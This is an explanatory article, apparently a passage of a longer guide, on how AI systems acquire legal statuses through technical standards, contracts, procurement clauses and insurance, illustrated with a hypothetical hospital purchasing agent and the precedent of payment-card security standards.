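# How an AI system can acquire a legal status without a single global regime: contracts, insurance, regulation, courts and access conditions

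## What is a legal status for an AI system, and how can a technical standard confer one?

A legal status is a classification that has legal consequences. A car that has passed its inspection may go on the road, and a building with an occupancy permit may take tenants. AI systems have begun to acquire similar statuses. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act classifies systems by their potential for harm and places extra obligations on companies whose systems are high-risk. A vendor can obtain a certificate for its product, and a court can decide that a chatbot is a tool of the company that runs it. Each status changes what somebody may do, what they owe, or what they have to prove, and none needs to make the system a legal person.

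No worldwide body assigns such labels to AI, but a growing number of technical standards exist. These are published specifications of how to build, test or manage something, and are usually voluntary when issued. A standard acquires legal force when somebody, such as a customer, insurer, regulator, court or owner of a valuable system, attaches a consequence to it. Electrical safety standards acquired force this way long ago. No general law obliges an American manufacturer to follow the standards of Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, points out that the electrical codes of the United States, Canada and Mexico accept fire sprinklers only if an approved third party such as Underwriters Laboratories has certified them.

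### A purchasing agent for a hospital group

In a hypothetical case, a small software vendor sells a purchasing agent, an AI system that reads stock levels, compares offers, places orders and pays invoices with little human supervision. The vendor rents the agent's language model from the large AI company that trained it. A hospital group with sites in two countries wants to use the agent and connect it to its suppliers' ordering systems and its bank. The AI company and the vendor are developers, because each built part of the system. The hospital group is the deployer, because it puts the agent to use. The suppliers and the bank are gatekeepers, because they control something valuable and can grant or refuse the agent access to it.

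Suppose that certification costs the vendor 60,000 dollars a year (an invented figure). A small firm doesn't have to buy it, but will pay if someone whose decision matters to it treats a certified agent differently from an uncertified one. The vendor pays once if the hospital group, an insurer and the bank all accept the same certificate, but pays 180,000 dollars a year if each requires a different one at the same price.

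### What it is, who answers for it, which rules govern it

Suppose the agent orders ten thousand catheters when the hospital needed one hundred, and the supplier asks to be paid. Arguments about such cases often confuse three separate questions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, separates them into layers. The status layer concerns what the system is in law: whether it has personhood, rights or moral agency. The attribution layer concerns who answers for the system's conduct and whose intention the law treats as behind it. The governance layer consists of the liability rules, regulation and insurance used to manage risk and compensate harm.

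Gervais and Nay use "status" more narrowly than lawyers often do, to mean personhood and what comes with it. "Certified", "registered" and "high-risk" are also statuses in the sense that they have consequences, but on this map they belong to the governance layer. The purchasing agent could be certified in one country and high-risk in the other without being a legal person in either.

Gervais and Nay argue that a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional, and make someone pay for it, without treating the agent as a person. First, attribution works one legal doctrine at a time, so a finding that supports a product-liability claim does not decide whether the agent has criminal intent or the capacity to make contracts. Second, responsibility stays with a human being or a company, and the agent's conduct serves as evidence about that party's design choices and the authority it delegated.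 They call this point about responsibility decisive, and it is hard to dispute, since fining a piece of software would serve no useful purpose. Third, attribution does not give the system any right to sue or to own property.

Their paper proposes a way to read existing law, and no court has adopted it as a test. At least one decision fits the proposal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) cite in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker. A Canadian tribunal refused to let the airline treat its website chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own words. The case was a simple consumer dispute, but the tribunal could decide who was responsible for the chatbot without giving it any standing of its own.

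A certificate, then, does not settle who pays for the catheters. It may influence the answer, and how much depends on how it came to be issued and what effect others have agreed to give it.

### From a document to a consequence

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something. Some are technical in the strict sense, such as a connector design or a uniform test of reliability. Others are management standards, which specify how an organisation should run its processes and handle its risks. Most are written in standards development organisations, where companies, often with academics and civil society groups, work towards consensus. A single firm's product can also become a standard because nearly everyone uses it. Mueller and Yoo's example is CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for computing on its chips.

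The next step is conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or audit that checks whether a system or an organisation meets the standard. If it does, a certification body issues a certificate, which is a third party's statement that the thing it assessed met a named standard on a given date. Legal consequences arise only when somebody outside the process relies on that statement, such as when the hospital group signs the contract, the insurer offers cover, the bank opens its payment interface, or a judge lets a jury see the audit file.

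People often overlook what a certificate covers and when it was issued. A certificate for a management standard covers the vendor's organisation, and the agent may never have been tested. The hospital's agent also runs on a rented model, so if the AI company replaces that model in June, a certificate from March describes a system that has since changed.

It also matters who performs each step. For ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI, two international bodies publish the text and separate certification firms do the auditing. For AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) develops and maintains the standard. According to its audit partner Schellman, AIUC also runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the detailed reports. The Cloud Security Alliance,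 an industry body that lets vendors add the certificate to its public registry, describes AIUC as a company that certifies, audits and insures AI agents. As an insurer, AIUC would have good reason to test hard, because it would pay when a certified agent does harm, but earning money from certificates would give it some reason to go easy. Which incentive is stronger presumably depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself carries.

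A standard that confers a legal status may not make an AI system safer, and the evidence from one older standard is discouraging. In The Regulatory Review's *Private Standards and Public Governance*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese discusses a statistical study of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. Companies that adopted it voluntarily showed only very slight improvements in toxic emissions and regulatory compliance. Controlling emissions is very different from purchasing software, and AI standards may do better. Still, a hospital group that buys a certified agent could improve its legal position considerably with almost no gain in safety.

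### Four kinds of legal effect

A legal effect is any change in rights, duties, liability or proof that follows from meeting or missing a standard. The four main kinds differ in what the vendor loses by missing the standard.

In the simplest case, the contract creates a duty. If the hospital group's contract obliges the vendor to keep the agent certified, a lapse in certification is a breach, and the hospital group can claim whatever remedy the contract and the law allow. Drafters usually create this duty through incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document part of the contract by naming it. Coglianese notes that a great many business contracts and, increasingly, government regulations incorporate private standards this way.

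A standard can also work as a condition of some benefit, such as insurance cover or a connection to a bank. A vendor that stays uncertified breaks no rule but goes without the benefit. In cyber insurance, Trout and colleagues note, a lapsed or misrepresented certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, can trigger a dispute over whether the policy pays at all. A condition can hurt a vendor more than a duty, because a bank can refuse a connection the same day, while damages for breach may take years of argument.

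Under a presumption of conformity, the law treats anyone who follows a recognised standard as meeting the matching legal requirement until someone proves otherwise. Under an affirmative defence, the defendant must prove a ground, such as holding a certificate, that defeats or limits the claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true. Trout and colleagues discuss proposals of both types, including one under which governments would license private organisations to verify AI products, and the developer or deployer of a product that passed would gain a presumption on the question of duty. They also warn that lawmakers may lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game. A certificate has these effects only if a legal rule provides for them. DQS, a firm that sells certification, concedes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself confer compliance with the EU's AI Act.

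A standard can serve as evidence in court even if nobody arranged in advance for it to have legal effect. A court deciding whether the vendor was careless can look at a standard to see what careful vendors do. Coglianese writes that private standards often define the duty of reasonable care, while Trout and colleagues expect that certification will almost never decide a negligence case under American common law. These claims are compatible, because a well-known standard can shape a court's idea of reasonable conduct and a particular certified defendant may still have behaved unreasonably. Trout and colleagues think the paperwork from certification may be worth more in court than the certificate, because it helps insurers defend their policyholders. It could just as well help the other side. If an auditor noted that the purchasing agent had no upper limit on order size, and the vendor did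 nothing, the hospital's lawyers will want to use that note as evidence against the vendor.

One certificate can have all these effects at once, for different people. The hospital group may hold the vendor to it as a duty, the bank may make it a condition of access, and a court may later consider it as one piece of evidence among many.

### Four standards for AI, compared

Trout and colleagues provide the fullest side-by-side comparison of the main AI standards. Cristian Trout, the lead author, and two of the co-authors work for AIUC, which publishes AIUC-1. They disclose this and say they compared all four standards on the same dimensions, relying on the published texts. The other co-authors reviewed the comparison for accuracy and fairness but take no position on AIUC-1's merits.

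| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | International Organization for Standardization (ISO), jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency | Cloud Security Alliance, a private body | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private firm |
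| First release | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Certificate available? | Yes | No, it is a voluntary framework | Yes | Yes |
| Revision | Every several years, probably five | Every several years | Unknown | Quarterly |
| Sets test scores? | No, though it requires reliability testing | No, though it recommends reliability testing | No, though it requires reliability testing | Yes, with tests every quarter |

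The standards also differ in what they cover. According to its abstract, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system (ISO/IEC, 2023). The NIST framework is similarly broad and applies to all kinds of machine learning. STAR for AI concentrates on the cybersecurity of systems built on language models, and AIUC-1 on AI agents in business use. Trout and colleagues left out the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice because it covers the underlying models. In the hospital case, those models would be the AI company's concern before the vendor's.

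Hallucinations, the fluent but unfounded statements that language models sometimes produce, illustrate how these frameworks differ. A purchasing agent might order a catalogue number that does not exist, or rely on a discount that no supplier offered. AIUC-1 has a dedicated control for this risk. It prescribes safeguards, including citations that users can check and groundedness filters, which test whether source material supports an answer, and the agent must pass an evaluation before the vendor gets its certificate. NIST's companion document on generative AI calls the risk "confabulation" and recommends ways to measure and reduce it but does not require them. STAR for AI has only a general control on validating outputs, which would catch a false catalogue number as an invalid output but prescribes no remedy. ISO/IEC 42001 has no provision specific to hallucinations. The closest one directs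 an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its systems, and leaves the rest to the organisation.

A vendor that says "we are certified" may mean that it has written down how it checks its agent, or that the agent reached a set score in a recent test. A hospital buyer can't tell which from the word "certified" alone and would have to ask.

A detailed standard has drawbacks. Trout and colleagues grant that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and changes fairly often, while ISO/IEC 42001 is flexible and can go years without revision. But they also estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that pace held, a standard revised every five years would stay the same through fifteen doublings.

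The choice of dimensions also affects the comparison. It includes frequent revision and fixed test scores, where AIUC-1 stands out, but someone with another employer might have added a row for legal weight. The order could reverse on that row, because Trout and colleagues themselves expect American courts to look to the NIST framework, the only one of the four that offers no certificate. AIUC-1 is also very young. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certifications for many years, observes that each new one takes several cycles to settle, as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask, and places AIUC-1 at the start of that process.

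### Why there is no single global regime

Governments have not come close to agreeing on one standard and one list of consequences, though in principle they could. Mueller and Yoo observe that most international cooperation on AI has produced broad principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, which give developers little idea of how to build anything. A single worldwide status would also have to mean something in legal systems that work differently. Gervais and Nay contrast the European Union, which regulates AI systems in advance, with the United States, where much of the law emerges from lawsuits and state statutes.

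The Council of Europe (2026), the continent's human rights organisation, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty in the field, and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page showed no date of entry into force and only one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council. The United States, Britain and Japan have signed, but China has not. Even in force, the convention would not create a common register of approved systems. The European Union has declared that it will apply the treaty's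 principles to private companies through its own AI Act, so European law would still determine how a system is classified there.

The larger economies have lately leaned towards national control. In the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement of 2 September 2026, ministers asked each member to make its own policy on emerging technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing them. Its chapter on standards deals mainly with trade, interoperability and competition, and the statement leaves the choice between AI models to consumers in a free market.

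Britain wants to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, the British Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it aims for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

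As of early December 2026, the compact is a proposal with no agreed text. It also has no British statute behind it for now. Business Quarter, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), reported that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Chatham House, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Even with such a compact in place, the hospital group's bank would still have to decide whether to let the purchasing agent in. Someone would have to turn "independent experts can check" into a test that a small vendor can take, and the bank would have to accept the result.

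## How does a contract make a voluntary standard binding?

The hospital group can make a voluntary standard binding on the vendor by having the vendor promise to follow it. Verbruggen (2019), in *Introduction – Regulating Private Regulators*, explains that contract law makes private rules binding between parties who choose to follow them, and that an association can bind its members through its bylaws. Associations have historically been key institutions for private rules, but commercial contracts have gained ground over the past two decades, particularly in global supply chains.

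Suppose the hospital group's contract contains the sentence "The vendor shall keep the agent certified to AIUC-1." A court would probably enforce it, but the sentence leaves open which edition applies, who checks, and what the vendor owes if the certificate lapses. Drafters fill those gaps with a fairly standard set of clauses. American and English courts treat these clauses broadly similarly, though the law of the hospital group's second country may differ.

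### The clauses and their remedies

The contract first incorporates the standard by reference, and the drafter has to choose between a fixed edition and the latest one. With a fixed edition, both sides know what they have agreed to. But AIUC-1 changes every quarter, so a three-year contract tied to one edition would end about twelve editions behind. Specifying "the latest edition" keeps the contract current but lets AIUC change the vendor's duties and costs without asking either party. A common compromise gives the vendor some months to adopt each new edition. In a dispute, the hospital group must prove that the contract clearly identified the document and show which edition applied on the day. Incorporation alone doesn't entitle the group to any money, because it only establishes what the vendor promised.

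In a warranty of conformity, the vendor promises that the agent meets the standard. The hospital group must prove that the agent fell short and that this caused its loss, but it does not have to prove carelessness, so a warranty claim is easier than a negligence claim. It can usually recover the difference in value between the promised agent and the one it got, plus losses both sides could have foreseen. If the standard required a limit on order size and the agent had none, those losses could include the cost of the unwanted catheters, less whatever the hospital group gets for reselling them. If the standard had no rule on order size, an agent that ordered ten thousand catheters could still meet it, and the hospital group would then have no claim under this clause.

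An audit right lets the hospital group inspect test results and logs. If the vendor refuses, the hospital group need only show that the clause covered its request to prove a breach, but damages will usually be tiny because a refused inspection rarely causes a measurable loss. A court order to open the records would be more useful. The clause is mostly useful for getting evidence for a warranty claim.

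A duty to report a lapse requires the vendor to tell the hospital group when the certificate expires, a test fails, or the AI company replaces the underlying model. The hospital group must prove that the vendor knew of the lapse and missed the deadline for reporting it. To recover the price of the catheters, the group must also show that a warning would have prevented the order, for instance because the group would then have required a person to approve purchases.

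The vendor's promises do not bind the AI company that trained the model. A pass-down clause, which American lawyers call a flow-down, therefore requires the vendor to put matching terms into its own contract with the AI company. If the vendor doesn't, the hospital group can claim from it whatever loss the omission caused. The hospital group can sue the AI company directly only if that second contract gives it the right to. Otherwise, the vendor has to pay first and then try to recover the money from the AI company.

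Agreed damages are a sum fixed in advance, say 2,000 dollars for each day without a certificate. The hospital group then has to prove the lapse but not its loss. American courts enforce such a sum if it is reasonable in view of the expected or actual loss. Since 2015, English courts have enforced it unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party claiming it. The hospital group normally cannot claim more than the agreed sum, even if its loss is larger.

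Finally, a suspension or termination clause lets the hospital group switch the agent off. The group must show that the event named in the contract has happened and that it gave any required notice. It recovers little or nothing from the suspension itself, but it can act the same day, and the vendor then has to decide whether to sue. If the group terminates without good grounds, it is in breach of the contract.

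### Payment cards: a private standard enforced by contract

Shops that accept payment cards have been subject to all these clauses for two decades. The big card brands once ran five separate security programmes with similar aims, according to the encyclopedia article *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*. They replaced the five sets of requirements with one common standard, PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council, a private body, maintains the standard. It leaves enforcement to others, as it stressed in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

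Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. The network has a contract with the acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, and the acquirer has a contract with the merchant. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* makes the bank responsible for the compliance of its merchants and their service providers. If a merchant does not comply, Visa charges the bank, which must pay and may not present the charge as one that Visa imposed on the merchant. Whether the bank can recover the money depends on its contract with the merchant.

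The February 2025 edition of Mastercard's *SPME Manual* requires everyone who handles card data to follow "the most current PCI Security Standards", so it incorporates the standards without fixing an edition. All merchants must comply, but how they prove it depends on their size.

| Merchant level | Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year | Proof of compliance | Maximum charge, first to fourth violation in a year |
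|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Annual assessment by an approved outside assessor or a certified internal one | 25,000 to 200,000 dollars |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Annual self-assessment, in some cases with an assessor | 25,000 to 200,000 dollars |
| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million | Annual self-assessment, which need not go to Mastercard | 10,000 to 80,000 dollars |
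| 4 | All others | Optional self-assessment, unless the law requires more | None listed |

Mastercard can also move a merchant to level 1 at its own discretion, for example after a confirmed breach. A merchant that grows into a higher level has up to a year to meet that level's requirements. The acquirer must explain the rules to its larger merchants, review their paperwork and report on level 1 and 2 merchants twice a year. Mastercard may audit the acquirer, and the ultimate sanction for a merchant is termination. As an incentive, merchants that use certain secure technologies can skip the annual proof but must still meet the standard. Visa may also waive its charges if a forensic investigation finds no sign of non-compliance before or during a breach.

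The bank that issued a customer's card has to replace it after a breach, but normally has no contract with the shop that lost the data. Some American states dealt with this by statute. Minnesota in 2007 barred merchants from keeping the most sensitive card data after a sale, a rule PCI DSS already contained, and made violators reimburse the issuing banks after a breach. Washington gave issuing banks a similar claim in 2010 against large merchants and processors that had failed to take reasonable care, but exempted those that had passed an annual PCI DSS assessment within the previous year. Nevada went furthest in 2009 by requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. It shields those that do from damages for a breach unless they caused it deliberately or through gross negligence.

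### Did the card standard work?

Compliance with PCI DSS has been patchy despite the penalties behind it. The telecoms company Verizon, which also assesses merchants, publishes how many organisations still meet every requirement when an assessor checks between annual certifications. In its 2015 report, 80% failed, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions. The share that passed rose to 55.4% in 2016, according to Information Security Buzz, but the same outlet's *Payments security compliance continues it's downward trend, finds Verizon report* (2020) put it at 27.9%. The card networks' chain of contracts was in place throughout, so its existence cannot explain a swing of that size.

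*Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) attributes low compliance with the standard to weak enforcement. Its main comparison, as reported in Help Net Security's *Weak enforcement keeps PCI DSS compliance low*, is that about 32% of organisations met all the PCI DSS requirements in 2022, against an estimated 92% for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The gap is weak evidence about causes because the two percentages probably don't measure the same thing. The PCI DSS figure counts only organisations that met every requirement, while the HIPAA figure estimates implementation.

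The explanation is still plausible, because a merchant's chance of paying anything seems very small. *The effects of breaches*, a survey of acquirers prompted by the large breaches of 2014, covered 1.14 million merchants. According to Digital Transactions, only 119 of them had suffered a breach in the previous year, and only two respondents reported fines, which averaged 18,500 dollars. Even if every breach had led to a fine of that size, the average cost would have been less than two dollars a year per merchant. LexisNexis' *Payment Card Industry Regulations Unknown and Misunderstood* (2013) warned that banks' claims for fraud losses could also reach millions and put small merchants out of business. But it reported that most merchants had never read the terms that exposed them to such claims, and at the survey's breach rate, a million-dollar loss would average about 104 dollars a year per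 merchant.

The card networks had more success applying a narrow rule to a short list of merchants. American Banker's *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data* reported that all of the roughly 1,250 largest American merchants had confirmed they did not store prohibited card data. Visa could follow up with each of them, which it could not do with a million small shops.

It is harder to establish whether compliance prevents breaches. Verizon found that none of the breached organisations it investigated had been fully compliant at the time. The standards council argued that a fully compliant company cannot suffer a breach, so any breached company must have been non-compliant. Vijayan (2015) called this circular but allowed that Verizon's findings gave it some support. That support is limited, because investigators look much harder at a company after a breach than an assessor does in a normal year,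 and with so many companies failing routine checks, they will usually find something. eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) covered a vendor-sponsored survey from that year in which 64% of compliant organisations reported no card breach in two years, against 38% of the others, though the compliant organisations may simply have had larger security budgets.

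The card industry is an encouraging precedent for how a standard for the purchasing agent could spread, because a contract can bind millions of businesses to private rules without any statute. But most of those businesses will do the minimum if nobody checks, which makes the industry a poor precedent for compliance.

### Governments as buyers of AI

Public buyers have begun to write such clauses for AI. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has drafted one. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the draft would have given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful" purpose and barred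 the system from refusing tasks because of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

This would have conflicted with the usage policies of AI developers. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Developers make it binding the same way a hospital would, by incorporating it by reference into their terms of service, normally in whatever version is current. A business that builds on the model has to hold its own customers to the policy. The purchasing agent's vendor therefore has obligations under both the hospital group's standard and the AI company's policy. If the two conflict, the vendor cannot comply with one contract without breaching the other.

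In its June draft, GSA withdrew the "any lawful" licence and limited the government's use to the purposes of each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, still prevails over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so contracting officers can use it before any formal rulemaking.

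GSA's final clause contains most of the terms a private drafter would use. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes outputs markedly more biased, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. According to Wiley, it has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order.

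Because the list of test factors is open-ended, a contractor cannot read the whole test in advance, as it could with a published standard. The June draft was closer to a published standard in one respect, because it sorted suppliers into four roles aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and gave each role its own pass-down terms. GSA dropped those definitions, and a subcontractor now comes under the clause if it handles government data.

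Pass-down also has a gap that drafting cannot fully close. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a contractor may never negotiate with its developer. In August the Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, commented on the June draft and called the pass-down duties unworkable for developers of such models (PSC 2026). GSA partly met the objection. Contractors need not pass on the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose code and data are public as well as their weights, but this exception does not cover models with only public weights.

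In the European Union, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission offers templates for AI procurement contracts. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates the current version to 5 March 2025 and describes it as non-binding. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* lists a full template for high-risk systems, a light one for others, and a commentary. The *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carry a disclaimer that they are a working document and do not reflect an official position of the Commission.

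For a hospital buyer, the most important article in the EU model clauses would be the one on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls it "an empty shell" because it leaves the substance to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* is much more favourable and reports that the clauses are fast becoming a source of best practice for private AI contracts. Both assessments can be right, since the clauses supply a structure and leave the numbers to the buyer. A hospital group without AI engineers could fill in the annexes by naming a technical standard and its edition, but it would then depend on what that standard tests.

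### What vendors take back

A contract's strong clauses about a standard can lose most of their value if its liability clause is weak. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* reports that most AI vendor agreements cap total liability at twelve months of fees, and that vendors routinely disclaim any warranty of performance. The cap normally also covers indemnities, which are the vendor's promises to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the customer.

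Suppose the hospital group pays 100,000 dollars a year for the agent, and the unwanted catheters cost 300,000 dollars. If the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, the group recovers only 100,000 dollars, even if it proves that the agent breached the standard and that the breach caused the order. A disclaimer could defeat the claim before the cap matters. If the vendor promised to hold a certificate but disclaimed any promise about how the agent would perform, the group could recover only what it lost because the certificate was missing, which may be nothing.

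Honigman, a law firm that advises on such deals, thinks customers have more leverage than vendors admit. It recommends that they reject blanket disclaimers and insist on accuracy thresholds or a duty to fix failures, along with proof of insurance that covers AI. But a small vendor may be unable to concede much. If the AI company capped its own liability at the modest yearly fees the vendor pays it, the vendor must pay out of its own pocket for anything it promises the hospital group above that amount.

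### When the agent itself agrees to the terms

The purchasing agent also makes contracts of its own, or at least appears to. It accepts the supplier's price, delivery terms and returns policy, perhaps by ticking a box that no employee of the hospital group sees.

The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as Baker McKenzie explains, defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include modern AI agents. Under the act, a contract does not lose legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, adds that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of it.

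Attribution then depends largely on authority. Baker McKenzie lists as evidence the permissions, credentials and instructions that a company gave its agent, and how the company presented the agent's authority to others. The hospital group gave the purchasing agent a login to the supplier's system and the power to pay invoices. If the agent exceeded a private spending limit, the supplier could reply that the order looked ordinary and came through the usual channel. The hospital group would have a much stronger case if it had told the supplier about the limit, or if their contract required a person to confirm any order above a certain size.

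Under the narrow doctrine of mistake, a buyer can also sometimes escape a contract if the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was an error. A sales clerk might well question an order a hundred times larger than usual, but if the supplier's system is also automated, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The judges looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program, and held the trades binding. Those programs followed fixed rules, but the developer of an agent built on a language model has a much vaguer idea of what it will do, so the test would be hard to apply to the catheter order.

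In a paper that the arbitration body AAA-ICDR presents in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman doubt that the market will resolve such uncertainty by itself. They want the organisations building agent commerce to settle questions of consent and record-keeping before courts do it case by case. The hospital group could start by keeping a log of what the agent saw and accepted. Without one, the group may be unable to prove even which returns policy applies.

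### Where the contract runs out

A patient whose operation is postponed because the agent bought the wrong catheters has no contract with the vendor. The hospital group and the vendor could give patients a right to enforce the standard, and Verbruggen mentions such third-party clauses. But a vendor has good reason to refuse, so the patient would normally have to sue for negligence or bring another claim that does not depend on a contract.

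A party to the contract may have little choice about its terms. A café cannot negotiate with Mastercard, which reserves sole discretion to interpret its data protection programme, and a small AI vendor has little power to change the terms set by the company that supplies its model. Unfair-terms rules help businesses less than consumers. The EU's general directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers. English law tests liability caps in a business's standard terms for reasonableness, even when the customer is another business. An American company would usually have to show that a term was unconscionable, which courts rarely accept in disputes between businesses.

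A vendor may also be unable to pay. If it becomes insolvent, the hospital group joins the vendor's other unsecured creditors and may recover only a small fraction of its damages. Under American bankruptcy law, a customer also generally cannot terminate a contract just because the vendor has filed for bankruptcy, and it may need the court's permission to terminate on other grounds. AI companies do fail. By November 2026, Crowell & Moring was reporting on the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI.

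These problems arise only once somebody has noticed the breach. In the card industry, most small merchants assess themselves, and Verizon noted in 2015 that even a professional assessment proves compliance only at that moment and for the sample checked. The hospital group could require the vendor to repeat the tests after every model change and send it the results, with automatic suspension if they don't arrive, but it would need someone on its own staff to read them.

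## How do insurers turn a standard into a condition of doing business?

A small vendor may be unable to pay damages, so customers often want proof of insurance before they sign. Businesses routinely refuse suppliers that cannot show the relevant cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Suppose the hospital group has such a rule, and every insurer willing to cover the purchasing agent requires a certificate showing that the standard has been met. The vendor then has to get certified to make the sale, although no law requires it and the hospital group may never have heard of the standard.

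### Four levers

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. It gives an insurer four ways to press businesses to meet a standard.

An insurer's bluntest option is to refuse to cover uncertified agents. This works only if most insurers do the same, because otherwise the vendor's broker can take the application elsewhere. An insurer can also charge certified vendors less, or make the standard a condition of the policy, for example by requiring the vendor to repeat its tests after every model change. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance think tank Geneva Association, lists model audits, third-party certifications, reporting duties and usage restrictions as terms that insurers may require.

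Finally, insurers can use an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. An exclusion for AI would give the vendor a very strong reason to get certified if it made an exception for certified systems. A blanket exclusion gives the vendor no reason to do so, because nothing it does will bring the cover back.

### What a certificate is worth in premium

Suppose the agent buys the wrong catheters for several hospitals, patients are hurt, and their claims against the vendor total 4 million dollars. If an uncertified agent has a 2% chance of causing such a loss in any year, the insurer expects to pay 80,000 dollars a year. It adds 40% for its expenses, its profit and the risk of a bad year, and charges 112,000 dollars. If certified agents have only a 0.5% chance of causing the loss, the same calculation gives a premium of 28,000 dollars. Certification again costs 60,000 dollars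 a year. All these figures are invented.

| | Yearly chance of the loss | Insurer's expected loss | Premium | Certification | Vendor's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 2% | $80,000 | $112,000 | none | $112,000 |
| Certified, and certified agents cause fewer losses | 0.5% | $20,000 | $28,000 | $60,000 | $88,000 |
| Certified, but certified agents cause just as many losses | 2% | $80,000 | $112,000 | $60,000 | $172,000 |

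The premium falls by 84,000 dollars, which leaves the vendor 24,000 dollars better off after paying for certification. The vendor breaks even if certification lowers the chance of a loss to about 0.93%.

The discount can last only if the certificate predicts losses. An insurer that charged 28,000 dollars to cover an agent with a 2% risk would lose 52,000 dollars a year on average, before expenses, and would have to raise the price or stop selling. The vendor would then pay 60,000 dollars for a certificate that did not reduce its insurance costs.

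It could take the insurer years to find out whether the certificate works. Among 100 certified vendors, it would expect one loss every two years if the certificate worked and two losses a year if it didn't. Even if the certificate were worthless, the insurer would have about a 13% chance of seeing no losses in the first year, compared with 61% if it worked. By the time several years of claims had come in, the standard might have changed many times.

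If careful vendors are the ones that get certified, certified agents will cause fewer losses even if certification changed nothing about them. An insurer would still be right to offer a discount, because it only needs certification to predict lower losses. But the discount would not be evidence that the standard makes agents safer.

An outside certificate also appeals to insurers because someone else pays for it. The loading in a $28,000 premium is $8,000, far too little to fund a thorough technical examination of each agent. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers use a customer's existing audit report to speed up underwriting.

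### If the certificate is false or has lapsed

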